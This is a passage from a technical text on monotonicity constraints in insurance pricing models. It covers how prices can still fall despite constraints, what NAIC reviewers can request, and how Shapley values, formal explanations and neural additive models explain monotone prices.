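A fall in the pure premium can be correct. If claims are cheaper at the high value, 96 euros is the right pure premium, and the constraint on frequency was right too. But it would be wrong to tell a regulator that the price rises with the factor. If the price has to rise, the insurer can constrain both models or constrain the pure premium directly. The table compares the two options for equally large groups of customers.

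| | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| True pure premium | 100 | 96 |
| Frequency and severity both constrained | 89 | 107 |
| Pure premium constrained | 98 | 98 |

When the insurer constrains both models, the severity model predicts the same cost per claim for both groups, 1,782 euros, which is the average over all their claims. The price now rises, but it is 11% too low for one group and 11% too high for the other. Constraining the pure premium instead leaves errors of only 2%.

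To constrain the pure premium directly, the insurer can fit one model to total losses with the Tweedie distribution. A Tweedie GLM implicitly assumes that frequency and severity move in the same direction, although Goldburd and colleagues find that such models often work well even when this is false. The insurer can also keep the two models, multiply their predictions and fit a third, constrained model to the products. Goldburd and colleagues describe a similar last step for policies that cover several perils, such as fire and wind, in which the insurer adds up the predicted losses and fits one model to the totals. Fitting this last model takes little data because predictions contain much less noise than claims.

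### One fact, several inputs

Boosting libraries constrain inputs, not facts about a customer. In XGBoost, any input the modeller does not name is unconstrained. A single event, such as a claim, can change several inputs at once, and the price may then fall even if all of them have constraints.

Suppose a model uses the number of past claims and their average size, and the price must rise with each. A driver with one claim of 5,000 euros then makes a second claim of 500 euros. The second claim multiplies the price by 1.15, but it also reduces the average size to 2,750 euros, which lowers the multiplier for average size from 1.30 to 1.10. The new price is 1.15 × 1.10 / 1.30 = 0.97 times the old one, so the second claim lowers it by 3%. Both constraints still hold, because the one on the number of claims only compares drivers whose claims have the same average size. The insurer could use the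 total amount claimed instead of the average, since a new claim cannot reduce either the number or the total.

Individual curves cannot reveal this problem because they change one input at a time. The insurer has to vary the fact itself:

1. Take a policy and add one claim to the driver's record.
2. Update every input that depends on the record.
3. Run the full rating calculation, down to the premium.
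4. Compare the result with the original premium, and repeat for many policies.

Overlapping inputs are hard to avoid. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) notes that highly correlated variables arise naturally, when an insurer adds outside data, and when a modeller derives new variables from old ones. According to the NAIC, each tree splits on only one of several redundant variables. Over thousands of trees, the effect of one fact can therefore be divided among several inputs, some of them unconstrained.

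An insurer may use a risk score from a vendor's model that it did not build. The insurer can constrain the price to rise with the score, but if the vendor's model sometimes lowers the score after a missed payment, the price falls too. Under item A.2.f in the NAIC's tree appendix, a Level 1 item, the insurer lists the variables behind the score. The insurer can use the list to find overlaps with its own inputs, but not to tell whether each variable raises or lowers the score. To test that, the insurer needs the vendor to score the same customer again with one fact changed.

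### Inputs that cannot move separately

A constraint that the price must fall with years licensed means that a 30-year-old licensed at 18 gets a lower price than an otherwise identical 30-year-old licensed at 20. At renewal, a driver is a year older as well as a year more experienced, and for a driver turning 70, the extra year of age may raise the price by more than the extra year of experience lowers it.

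A constraint on years licensed compares drivers who differ only in that input. If the model also includes current age and the age at which the driver got the licence, no such drivers exist, because the two ages determine years licensed. Suppose each year of experience lowers the price by 2%, but getting a licence at 18 instead of 20 multiplies it by 1.08. A 30-year-old licensed at 18 has two more years of experience than one licensed at 20 but pays 0.98² × 1.08 ≈ 1.04 times as much, even though the model satisfies the constraint exactly.

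The insurer can find such cases by changing the date on the licence and recalculating everything that depends on it. A separate test moves the whole policy forward by a year, which shows what the customer will see at renewal.

### Missing values

A customer can also avoid the constraint by leaving a question blank, because missing values have no place in the order. Like XGBoost, H2O's GBM learns which branch to send them down at each split, but only if the training data contain missing values, according to *Missing Values*, a page of H2O's documentation. Otherwise, it sends them down the branch that received more of the training data. The GBM also treats a category that did not appear in training as missing.

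The majority rule is risky for claims history. If every training record was complete and most drivers had no claims, the rule will usually group a driver with an unknown record with the claim-free drivers. A driver with three claims might then pay 600 euros if the insurer finds the record and 420 if it doesn't.

An insurer can test how missing values affect the premium by blanking out one input at a time and comparing the result with the premiums for the best and worst known values. If leaving an input blank gives a customer a lower premium than the true value would, the customer has an incentive to withhold it. The NAIC expects the modeller to explain how the model handles missing values, including in new data (item A.3.d, Level 1).

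### Tiers and refitted tables

Insurers often group scores into tiers and give each tier one multiplier. If the score is monotone and the multipliers rise from tier to tier, the price stays monotone. But an insurer may base the multipliers on each tier's claims, and random variation in those claims can put two multipliers in the wrong order. With multipliers of 1.00, 1.20, 1.15 and 1.50, one more claim could move a driver from the second tier to the third and cut the price by 4%. Isotonic regression on the multipliers would fix this. The insurer can detect the problem by looking for policies that an extra claim moves across a tier boundary.

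A bigger change occurs when the insurer replaces the model with a table. *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) combines a GBM with a neural network, groups each factor's values according to the model's average effects, and fits a new GLM to the groups. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) does much the same with an additive model. Fitting the new GLM estimates the multipliers from the claims again, so the original model's constraints do not carry over. The new GLM can also give quite different prices. On the French motor data, the 2023 paper's GLM came within about 5% of the original model for a low-risk and a medium-risk profile, but for a 72-year-old with a bonus-malus score of 190 it predicted 0.36 claims a year instead of 0.52. An insurer that files such a table therefore has to test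 the table itself, even if it has proved that the original model is monotonic.

Some tiers also stay fixed after the first sale. The NAIC gives prior claims as an example of a characteristic that insurers often record when a policy starts and never update. A driver whose record worsens later keeps the old tier, while a new customer with the same record pays more. The insurer should therefore run each test for both a new customer and a renewal.

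### Manual adjustments, caps and demand

Managers sometimes change individual rates after modelling, for example to match a competitor. Lowering all prices by 5% preserves their order, but lowering only one multiplier can put it below a neighbour it should exceed. A discount can also reverse the order if the same fact that raises the price qualifies the customer for the discount. Suppose a claim adds 8% to the premium, and drivers with a claim can take a safety course that earns 10% off. A driver who has a claim and takes the course pays 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.972 times the old premium. The test should therefore apply every discount the customer would qualify for after the change.

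A cap on renewal increases makes the premium depend on what the customer paid last year. The two drivers below differ only in their claims and last year's premiums, and the cap is 20%.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Past claims | 3 | 2 |
| Last year's premium | 400 | 500 |
| New premium before the cap | 640 | 560 |
| Highest premium under the cap | 480 | 600 |
| Premium charged | 480 | 560 |

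Driver A has more claims and pays less. If last year's premium is held fixed, another claim can raise a customer's premium or leave it at the cap, but never lower it, so a test that varies only the number of claims would miss the problem. To detect it, the insurer also has to vary last year's premium, or compare the renewal price with the price for an identical new customer. Some states may also object to the cap itself as unfairly discriminatory.

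Demand-based adjustments, where the law allows them, use a prediction of how customers will react to a price. Goldburd and colleagues mention renewal as one of the outcomes that a GLM can predict. Suppose expected costs, including expenses, rise with annual mileage from 500 to 540 euros, but the insurer expects high-mileage drivers to compare prices more often and cuts its profit margin on them from 10% to 1% of costs. The premium then falls from 550 to about 545 euros as mileage rises. Calculating the premium with and without the adjustment shows whether the adjustment causes the reversal.

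### What a reviewer can request

The NAIC's tree appendix, which is guidance, not law, does not include this kind of test, but four of its items give a reviewer most of what it requires.

| Item | Level | What the insurer provides |
|---|---|---|
| C.3.a | 1 | Support for every calculation, judgement or adjustment between the model's values and the filed rates, including scores and tiers |
| C.9.d | 1 | Documentation that reproduces the rate for any theoretical risk |
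| C.7.b | 3 | Results of any tests for large changes in premium after a small change in one characteristic |
| C.7.g | 3 | A way to calculate a customer's premium, ideally a spreadsheet |

C.3.a is the most useful starting point because it covers tiers and manual changes and requires the insurer to explain each significant difference from the model. With the C.9.d documentation, a reviewer can also recalculate prices. For this, the NAIC accepts a full set of tree diagrams, a set of if-else statements or a table of every combination of characteristics. A table for nine factors can run to a billion rows, so the if-else statements are usually the practical choice. All three forms end at the model's prediction, so the reviewer needs the filed rating manual for the remaining steps to the premium.

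C.7.b is a limited check because the reviewer asks whether the insurer ran sensitivity tests, and an insurer that ran none has no results to provide. The NAIC also suggests looking at a graph of average model predictions, but that graph cannot show a reversal caused later by a cap or discount. A calculator under C.7.g lets the reviewer run the test directly, and if it displays the result after each step, the reviewer can see where the order first reverses. But the calculator is a Level 3 item, so many reviewers will never ask for one. The NAIC also acknowledges that for credit and telematics models, which score payment records and driving behaviour, the reviewer may be able to get the score but not the data behind it.

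Under Level 2 request B.4.f, the insurer supplies five to ten sample records with the model's output for each. With little extra work, the insurer could choose pairs of customers who differ in a single fact and add their final premiums, so that the reviewer could check the direction of several important effects without doing any calculations.

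## What a monotone but opaque model can explain about a price

A final premium that is monotone in past claims may still come from a model with 2,000 trees. Suppose a customer with a recent claim asks why she pays 550 euros. The constraint guarantees that the claim did not make her policy cheaper, but it does not determine how much of the 550 euros the claim accounts for, or whether the same claim would have cost another customer as much.

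### What the constraint adds to a plot

A partial dependence plot, which the NAIC accepts as evidence of direction, averages over policies, so it cannot prove the direction for any single customer. If an extra claim raises the price by 3 euros for half of the policies and lowers it by 1 euro for the other half, the plot still rises by (3 − 1)/2 = 1 euro. A hard constraint prevents an extra claim from lowering the price of any policy.

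The constraint also makes the plot more informative, because price rises for some policies can no longer cancel out falls for others. If the plot for a constrained factor is flat, the factor has no effect on the price of any policy used to make the plot. If the plot rises by 100 euros, the price rises by 500 euros or more for at most one policy in five, since a larger share would push the average rise above 100 euros. Neither conclusion holds without the constraint.

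An insurer whose whole price is monotone can safely tell customers that fewer claims will not raise their price, provided the model year and the other inputs stay the same. The insurer can also give counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different outcome, for example "if you drove 10,000 kilometres a year instead of 15,000, your premium would be below 500 euros". If the price is monotone in mileage, the premium also stays below 500 euros at every lower mileage. Without monotonicity, a customer who cut her mileage to 8,000 kilometres might find her premium above 500 euros again. Monotonicity also makes the cut-off easy to find, because a prediction at the midpoint of the remaining range rules out half of it. Seven predictions are enough for a factor with 128 values.

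*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists monotonicity among the assumptions people often make without noticing when they rely on such explanations. Another is that people can change one factor without changing others. In the paper's example, an applicant who needs a higher income to get a loan finds a better-paid job. The new job resets the length of employment, which the lender also considers, so the applicant may still not qualify. An insurer's advice can fail in the same way when one event changes several rating factors.

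### Two models with identical plots

To see what the constraint leaves open, consider two invented pricing models with two yes-or-no factors. Let $c$ be 1 if the driver had a claim in the last three years, and let $p$ be 1 if the car is powerful. Each is true for half of the policies, independently of the other. The annual prices in euros are

$$\text{Model A: } 300 + 100c + 100p, \qquad \text{Model B: } 350 + 200cp.$$

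| | No claim, ordinary car | Claim, ordinary car | No claim, powerful car | Claim, powerful car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policies | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Price in model A | 300 | 400 | 400 | 500 |
| Price in model B | 350 | 350 | 350 | 550 |

Both models are monotone in both factors and have an average price of 400 euros. To draw the partial dependence plot for claims, the analyst sets $c$ to 0 for everyone and averages the prices, then does the same with $c$ set to 1. In model A, the averages are (300 + 400)/2 = 350 and (400 + 500)/2 = 450. In model B, they are (350 + 350)/2 = 350 and (350 + 550)/2 = 450, so the two plots are identical. The plots for power are identical too, because each formula is symmetric in the two factors.

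Yet a claim adds 100 euros to every driver's price in model A, while in model B it adds nothing for an ordinary car and 200 euros for a powerful one. An insurer that used model B and relied on the plot to tell customers that a claim adds 100 euros would be wrong about all of them. The models also divide the total cost differently. Prices in model B are 50 euros higher than in model A for customers with neither a claim nor a powerful car and for those with both, and 50 euros lower for everyone else.

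Individual curves do distinguish the models. In model A, every curve rises by 100 euros. In model B, half of the curves are flat and half rise by 200. But the curves do not show why they differ, so the analyst has to sort them by the other factors until a pattern appears. This is easy with two factors and much harder with nine, where the effect of a claim may depend on several characteristics at once. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, searched for such patterns in a monotone neural network with ten inputs. They found some interaction in two pairs of inputs, using a measure of interaction strength and plots of two factors at a time. A search by pairs can miss an effect that appears only when three factors combine.

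### Reasons for an adverse decision

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives some customers a right to reasons for decisions based on their credit reports, including a higher charge for insurance. Many US insurers use a credit-based insurance score, which predicts claims from a customer's credit record. Under the FCRA, as Barocas and colleagues explain, consumers receive a list of at most four "key factors", which the industry calls reason codes. Typical ones are the number of recent credit inquiries and the length of the credit history. This duty covers only credit information, so it does not require an insurer to explain the whole premium.

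Lenders must also follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It does not apply to insurance, but its official interpretation suggests two ways to choose which reasons to give an applicant, and a firm could use either for an insurance score. The lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average score of applicants who just passed, or with the average of all applicants, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. The notice does not have to state the direction of an effect, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

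Credit bureaus and scoring firms argue that monotonicity lets machine-learning models give such reasons. *Training Tree-based Machine-learning Modeling Algorithms* (Jordan, Turner and Antony, 2020), a patent application by the credit bureau Equifax, describes adjusting decision trees until every input has a monotone relationship with the prediction. The same model can then produce both the prediction and the reason codes, whereas other systems need a separate model for each. *Trusted AI*, a blog post by the credit scoring company FICO, calls monotonicity essential to building trust in models for regulated industries. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, want monotonicity to be a general requirement for credit models. In their view, a model that violates an expected direction cannot provide reasonable explanations.

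The argument is strongest when the notice leaves out the direction. A customer who reads "number of recent credit inquiries" will assume that fewer inquiries would have been better. That assumption may be false for her in an unconstrained model, but it is never false in a model that is monotone in inquiries, so she can act on the reason without knowing anything else about the model.

But monotonicity does not determine which reasons belong on the list. Both methods in the official interpretation need a score for each factor, which a traditional scorecard or model A provides but model B does not. In model B, the driver with a claim and a powerful car pays 200 euros more than the others because she has both. The model does not divide this amount between the claim and the car, so the insurer has to choose a rule for dividing it.

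Naming the main reason for a price also requires choosing a customer to compare with, and that choice can change the answer even for a model as simple as A. Suppose a price rises by 100 euros per claim and by 20 euros per 1,000 kilometres driven in a year, and a customer has one claim and drives 18,000 kilometres. Compared with a claim-free customer who drives 14,000 kilometres, she pays 100 euros more for the claim and 80 for the distance, so the claim is the main reason. Compared with a claim-free customer who drives 10,000 kilometres, she pays 100 euros more for the claim and 160 for the distance, so the distance is the main reason.

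Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how often the main reason for declining an applicant changes with the approved applicants used for comparison. They compared each declined applicant with 50 applicants whom a boosted tree model had narrowly approved, chosen either at random or as the most similar to the declined applicant. Switching from random to similar applicants changed the main reason for 32% of those declined. In one pronounced case, an applicant with a recent late payment was using 53% of the available credit. Late payments were the main reason in the random comparison. The similar applicants all had late payments too, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the main reason.

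Sudjianto and Burakov do not describe their trees as monotone, and in the same case a long credit history counted against the applicant. The applicant's history went back 294 months, while the randomly chosen approved applicants averaged 81 months. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their simulation so that a short history lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit. A constraint that keeps the predicted risk from rising as the history gets longer would have prevented a long history from counting against the applicant in a comparison with someone whose history is shorter.

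FICO also supplements monotonicity with a limit on complexity. Each hidden unit in its neural networks can combine at most two inputs, so that analysts can examine every learned relationship separately. Nair and colleagues also object to the steps in a tree model's predictions, which a monotonicity constraint does not remove, because no reason code can justify different predictions for two nearly identical applicants on either side of a cut-off.

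### Shapley values on a monotone model

The most common rule for dividing a prediction among its inputs is the Shapley value. The version with a fixed baseline begins with a reference customer $\boldsymbol{x}'$ and changes her characteristics one at a time into those of the actual customer $\boldsymbol{x}$, recording how much each change moves the prediction. The size of each movement can depend on the order of the changes, so the method averages over all possible orders. With $n$ factors, the share of factor $i$ is

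$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(\boldsymbol{x}_{S \cup \{i\}};\, \boldsymbol{x}'_{\text{rest}}) - f(\boldsymbol{x}_S;\, \boldsymbol{x}'_{\text{rest}})\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all factors, $S$ contains the factors that have already changed, and "rest" stands for those still at their baseline values. The shares add up to the difference between the two customers' predictions. Nine factors require 2⁹ = 512 predictions.

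*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this version respects monotonicity. If the model never decreases in a factor, raising the customer's value of that factor cannot reduce the factor's share. This is because the two predictions in each bracket of the formula differ only in factor $i$, which has the customer's value in the first and the baseline value in the second. Raising the customer's value cannot lower the first prediction and does not affect the second. By the same reasoning, the share is never negative if the customer's value is at or above the baseline.

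*Explaining Risks* (2025) shows that if changing one factor always adds at least as much to the prediction as changing another, whatever else has already changed, the first factor's share is at least as large as the second's. So if a recent claim always adds at least as much to the prediction as an older one, the older claim will not get the larger share.

Nair and colleagues applied the method to their monotone network, which predicted defaults for simulated credit card customers and had constraints on six of its ten inputs. Their reference customer had a 1.6% risk of default. For a declined applicant with a risk of 29.4%, a short credit history accounted for 60% of the gap and credit inquiries in the last 12 months for 31%. Credit card inquiries over 24 months accounted for only 6%, possibly because the two inquiry counts overlap. Nair and colleagues therefore recommend treating strongly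 correlated inputs as a single factor, which gave inquiries a joint share of 36%. For a second applicant, total debt, one of the four inputs without a constraint, was much larger than the reference customer's but had a negative share, as if owing more had lowered the risk.

Other versions of the Shapley value can break the link with monotonicity. The conditional version has no baseline customer. Instead, it averages the model's predictions over the training records that match the customer on the factors known so far. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, relabelled here for insurance. A claim adds 100 euros to the price, and parking on the street instead of in a garage adds 1 euro. The data contain three equally common kinds of customer: those with a claim who park on the street, those with a claim who have a garage, and those without a claim who park on the street. The table shows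 how much of the price each version attributes to parking for a customer who has had a claim. The fixed baseline is a claim-free customer with a garage.

| Parking | Amount added to the price | Parking's share, conditional version | Parking's share, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | 100 | 16.1 | 0 |
| Street | 101 | −7.9 | 1 |

The conditional version gives street parking a negative share, although street parking raises the price. In these data, everyone with a garage has had a claim, so the method attributes part of the claim's effect on the price to the garage. A regulator who saw these shares might conclude that the model violated its constraint.

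The problem disappears if the factors are independent, but rating factors seldom are. Averaging the fixed-baseline version over many baseline customers also preserves the property. Scott Lundberg, who helped develop one widely used fast algorithm for tree models, told Sundararajan and Najmi that it computes a conditional version based on the distribution the trees imply. An insurer planning to show a regulator Shapley plots for a constrained GBM should therefore check which version its software calculates.

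Even with a fixed baseline, the sizes of the shares depend on the method. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the cube of the sum of two inputs, which increases with each input. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 5 and 1, the function goes from 0 to 216. The Shapley value attributes 170 to the larger input and 46 to the smaller. Integrated gradients, which changes both inputs gradually and at the same time, attributes 180 and 36. Under both methods, the shares are positive and add up to 216. The choice of baseline is just as open, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) warns that neither zero nor the average is always a good one.

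A share can also differ from the amount a customer would save without the feature. If the baseline is a customer with neither a claim nor a powerful car, the driver with both gets a share of 100 euros for the claim in model A and ½ × (200 + 0) = 100 euros in model B. Her two shares are the same under both models, but without the claim she would pay 100 euros less in model A and 200 euros less in model B.

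### Formal explanations

A formal explanation identifies facts that guarantee a prediction, rather than dividing the prediction into shares. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the customer's characteristics that fixes the outcome, whatever the values of the others. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of characteristics that could lead to a different outcome if changed. In both cases, "minimal" means that no characteristic can be left out of the set.

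For most models, checking that some factors can vary without changing a customer's class means searching a huge number of combinations. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows that monotonicity reduces this search to two predictions. The algorithm sets all of those factors to their lowest values, then to their highest. The prediction for every other combination lies between these two, so if both put the customer in the same class, every combination does.

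Their example is a student's grade. The score is the higher of the mark for an optional project and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%) marks. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more earns an A. The student has 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and no project. The algorithm lets the marks vary one at a time, and restores a mark to its original value if the grade could change.

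| Mark allowed to vary | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | C | A | Restore, and include in the explanation |
| Exam | E | A | Restore, and include in the explanation |
| Homework | A | A | Leave free |
| Project, with homework still free | A | A | Leave free |

The student's quiz and exam marks guaranteed an A, whatever the homework and project marks were. The algorithm needs two predictions per factor and no access to the inside of the model, so it works as well for a model with 2,000 trees as for a short formula.

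Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their formal method with Anchor, a tool that looks for explanatory rules by testing samples. Anchor's rule failed for some combination of inputs in 64% of 39 bankruptcy cases and 19% of 69 diabetes cases. Anchor also ran the model an average of 1,217 times per bankruptcy case, compared with 24 for the formal method. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), finding one formal explanation is easy in theory for monotone models and hard for random forests and other tree ensembles, although good algorithms often manage it in practice. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls monotonicity the most important assumption that makes such explanations computable. This is stronger support for the industry's claim than the industry's own publications offer.

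The method explains classes, so an insurer could ask why a premium is above 450 euros, for example, but not why it is exactly 550. With a single cut-off at 450 euros, models A and B classify every customer identically, so their formal explanations are the same. In both, a driver with a claim and a powerful car is above the cut-off because of both factors, and the explanation does not show that in model B a claim adds nothing to some drivers' premiums.

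The two-prediction test also requires the model to be monotone in every factor. An insurer that leaves driver age unconstrained can hold age at the customer's own value and apply the test to the constrained factors. The explanation is still guaranteed to hold, but it always includes age, even when age makes no difference. In the French motor data, with three constrained factors out of nine, every explanation would include the other six.

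A customer's price can have several valid explanations. The order in which the algorithm tests the factors determines which one it finds, so an insurer could choose an order that favours unobjectionable reasons. Listing every explanation would prevent this, but Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that even deciding whether there are more than a given number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In their tests on small datasets, listing them all took almost no time beyond that needed to run the model.

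### Rudin's objection

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should "stop explaining black box machine learning models" and use models that are understandable in themselves. An explanation that matched an opaque model for every customer would amount to the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some customers, without showing which ones. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate on data with a limited number of meaningful columns, the kind insurers use. Model B supports her point about explanations even though it is monotone, because its partial dependence plot gives the correct average of what a claim costs customers but the wrong amount for every one of them.

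Koklev cites Rudin but concludes that well-chosen monotonicity constraints often "deliver interpretability with small accuracy losses". His benchmark measured the accuracy losses, but not whether anyone understood the constrained models better. The two positions are closer than they seem. Rudin's definition of an interpretable model mentions monotonicity as one kind of domain knowledge that a model can respect, and Koklev describes constraints as one way to make a model more interpretable, not fully interpretable. They disagree about whether a model made of 2,000 monotone trees is understandable enough.

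What the model can explain depends partly on who is asking. If a customer wants to know what she would pay without her claim, the insurer can rerun the model with the claim removed instead of giving her a simplified explanation. The resulting difference of 200 euros is exact. Rudin's objection applies to summaries that stand in for the model, not to recalculations like this one. The monotonicity constraint also ensures that removing a claim never raises the price.

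A regulator who wants to know how the insurer treats all its customers, however, has to rely on summaries, because nobody can recalculate the price for every combination of factors. Koklev notes that Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires firms to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The two models have different logic, since each factor adds a fixed amount in model A and only the combination matters in model B, but an insurer that disclosed the directions of the effects and the partial dependence plots would give the same information about both.

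## Additive models that are both monotone and readable

Models A and B in the previous section had identical partial dependence plots but produced different prices, because a plot of an opaque model only summarises it. An additive model is a sum of separate curves, one per factor, sometimes with a few two-factor terms. Its plots show the whole model, so anyone who has all of them can calculate every price.

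### Why the plots are the whole model

With a log link, the curves and two-factor terms of an additive model add up to the logarithm of the prediction, so the predicted frequency, severity or pure premium is a product, as in a GLM:

$$\mu = e^{\beta_0} \times \prod_j e^{f_j(x_j)} \times \prod_{j<k} e^{f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)}.$$

The multiplier for factor $j$ is $e^{f_j(x_j)}$, which an insurer can print for every value of the factor. Each two-factor term adds a two-way table, which the insurer can also draw as a heat map. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) says that the graphs of a model without two-factor terms describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, and that surfaces are harder to visualise than curves.

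Model B can be written as a base price of 350 euros and one such table. The table multiplies the base price by about 1.57 for a driver with both a claim and a powerful car, and by 1.00 for everyone else. A regulator with this table can see at once that a claim adds nothing to the price of insuring an ordinary car.

If the frequency and severity models are both additive with log links, so is the pure premium model, because the pure premium is their product and the logarithm of a product is a sum. An actuary can multiply the two sets of tables and see whether the pure premium rises with a factor, even where frequency rises and severity falls.

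### Monotonicity as one requirement among six

Laub and colleagues define an interpretable pricing model as one that meets requirements specific to its field, chosen so that people can easily understand how inputs affect the price. They list six for insurance. The table compares their Actuarial Neural Additive Model with a GBM that has monotonicity constraints.

| Requirement | Actuarial Neural Additive Model | Constrained GBM |
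|---|---|---|
| Transparent main effects | One exact curve per factor | Plots of averages or of single policies |
| Transparent interactions | One surface for each chosen pair | The analyst has to search for them |
| Ranking of factors by importance | How much each curve or surface varies | Possible, but the ranking depends on the method |
| Sparsity, meaning only important terms | Selection in three stages | Thousands of trees |
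| Monotonicity | Lattices for the constrained factors | Directions set before training |
| Smoothness | A penalty on bends in the curves | The price changes in steps |

Laub and colleagues regard the first three as the main reason people accept GLMs as interpretable. Monotonicity and smoothness are practical requirements. The constrained GBM fully meets only monotonicity, while the Belgian GLM meets the first three but is not monotone.

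### How the Actuarial Neural Additive Model works

The model gives each factor and each chosen pair its own small component:

$$g(\mu) = \beta + \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i(X_i) + \sum_{j<k} \alpha_{jk}\, h_{jk}(X_j, X_k),$$

where $g$ is the link function, $s_i$ a curve, $h_{jk}$ a surface, and the $\alpha$'s are trained weights. Most components are neural networks. Nobody has to understand the weights inside them, because a network with one or two inputs can be replaced by a table of its outputs.

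Laub and colleagues use a lattice instead of a network for the curve of any factor that should be monotone, and for any surface that includes that factor. A one-dimensional lattice is a piecewise-linear curve. They chose lattices over a penalty to get a hard constraint, which the usual projection enforces during training.

The guarantee also depends on the signs of the $\alpha$'s, since a negative weight would turn a rising lattice into a falling one. The paper constrains only the lattice values, so an insurer should check the signs of these weights or plot each curve after multiplying by its weight.

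The smoothness penalty applies to main effects only, because too many penalties could reduce accuracy. It measures how much the slope of a curve changes along a series of evenly spaced points. If the points are a distance $h$ apart and $d_i$ is the slope between point $i$ and the next one, the penalty with weight $\omega$ is

$$\frac{\omega}{h} \sum_{\text{curves}} \sum_i \left| d_i - d_{i-1} \right|.$$

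When $h$ and $\omega$ are both 1, a curve through 0, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.13 has a penalty of 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.09. A jagged curve through 0, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.13 has a penalty of 0.15 + 0.13 = 0.28. Only a straight line has no penalty, so a large $\omega$ pushes each curve towards a constant effect per unit, as in a simple GLM.

Nine factors could have 36 two-factor terms, and 20 could have 190. Laub and colleagues choose the terms in three stages:

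1. They train several models with main effects only, from different random starting weights, and average how much each factor's curve varies. The factors with the most variation stay.
2. They add one pair at a time to the model from stage 1, using only pairs whose two factors both survived. For each pair, they retrain only the surface and the two curves involved, then keep the pairs that most improve the fit on validation data.
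3. They retrain all the chosen terms together, and only now add the smoothness penalty and the separation rule described below.

The modeller decides how many terms to keep at each stage. The rule in stage 2 saves computing time but can miss some interactions. If a factor raises costs for half of the customers and lowers them equally for the other half, its own curve is flat, so stage 1 drops it and its interaction is never tested.

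### Keeping curves and surfaces apart

Different combinations of curves and surfaces can give the same prices. For example, adding any function of past claims to the claims curve and subtracting it from a surface that includes claims changes the plots but not the prices. Laub and colleagues therefore centre every curve and surface so that it averages zero, and penalise any correlation between a curve and the surfaces that share its factor. They call this marginal clarity.

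Model B shows the effect of this rule. Its average price is 400 euros. The curve for claims is −50 without a claim and +50 with one, and the curve for power has the same two values. The surface contains what is left:

| | Ordinary car | Powerful car |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | +50 | −50 |
| Claim | −50 | +50 |

For an ordinary car, a claim adds 100 through the curve and subtracts 100 through the surface, so the price stays at 350. The whole model is monotone in claims even though the surface is not.

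In the Actuarial Neural Additive Model, the separation rule, which discourages correlation between a surface and the curves of its factors, conflicts with the requirement that a surface including a constrained factor be monotone. Suppose past claims and the other factor in a surface are independent. If the surface never falls as past claims increase and rises somewhere, its average over the other factor also rises, so the surface is correlated with a rising claims curve. It can therefore satisfy both rules only if it ignores claims or if the claims curve is flat. Because the separation rule is only a penalty, training settles on a compromise, and part of the effect of claims may appear in the surface instead of the curve.

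### Accuracy against other pricing models

Laub and colleagues tested the model on simulated claim sizes and on claim frequency in the Belgian motor data. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on test data for six of the seven models they compared. It is lower when the observed claims are more probable under the model.

| Model | Simulated, low noise | Simulated, high noise | Belgian claims |
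|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 2.64 | 5.17 | 0.3803 |
| GAM with smooth curves | 1.69 | 4.28 | 0.3840 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1.80 | 4.45 | 0.3801 |
| GBM | 1.72 | 4.57 | 0.3798 |
| Neural network | 2.16 | 4.86 | 0.3795 |
| Actuarial Neural Additive Model | 1.65 | 4.25 | 0.3788 |

The simulations favour additive models because Laub and colleagues generated the claims from two curves and three surfaces. Each dataset had 50,000 observations and ten factors, two of which had no effect. The selection procedure dropped those two and found the three true pairs at both noise levels. The GBM still had the lowest average absolute error, 665 against 699 with low noise and 1,045 against 1,167 with high noise. Laub and colleagues also removed the most extreme claims, 0.8% of the low-noise data and 4% of the high-noise data, so the results are weak evidence about large losses.

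On the Belgian data, the additive model's score was 0.4% better than the GLM's and 0.3% better than the GBM's. It also had the lowest squared and absolute errors. These figures come from a single split, so they are better evidence that making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here than that the additive model is superior. The GAM did worse than the GLM despite having more flexible curves, which suggests that how the models were fitted mattered as much as their type.

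The final Belgian model has seven curves and five surfaces, so a price is a base value times twelve multipliers. The selection dropped the type of cover, fleet membership, the use of the car and the policyholder's sex. None of the surfaces includes the bonus-malus level, so the conflict described above does not arise. The bonus-malus effect is a single rising curve, which an insurer could print as 23 multipliers, one for each level.

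Laub and colleagues did not compare this model with an unconstrained version, so the constraint's effect on predictive performance is unknown. *dnamite* (2025), which describes a software package for neural additive models, reports one such comparison on medical data. The AUC was 0.8484 with constraints on several inputs and 0.8521 without them.

### Explainable boosting machines

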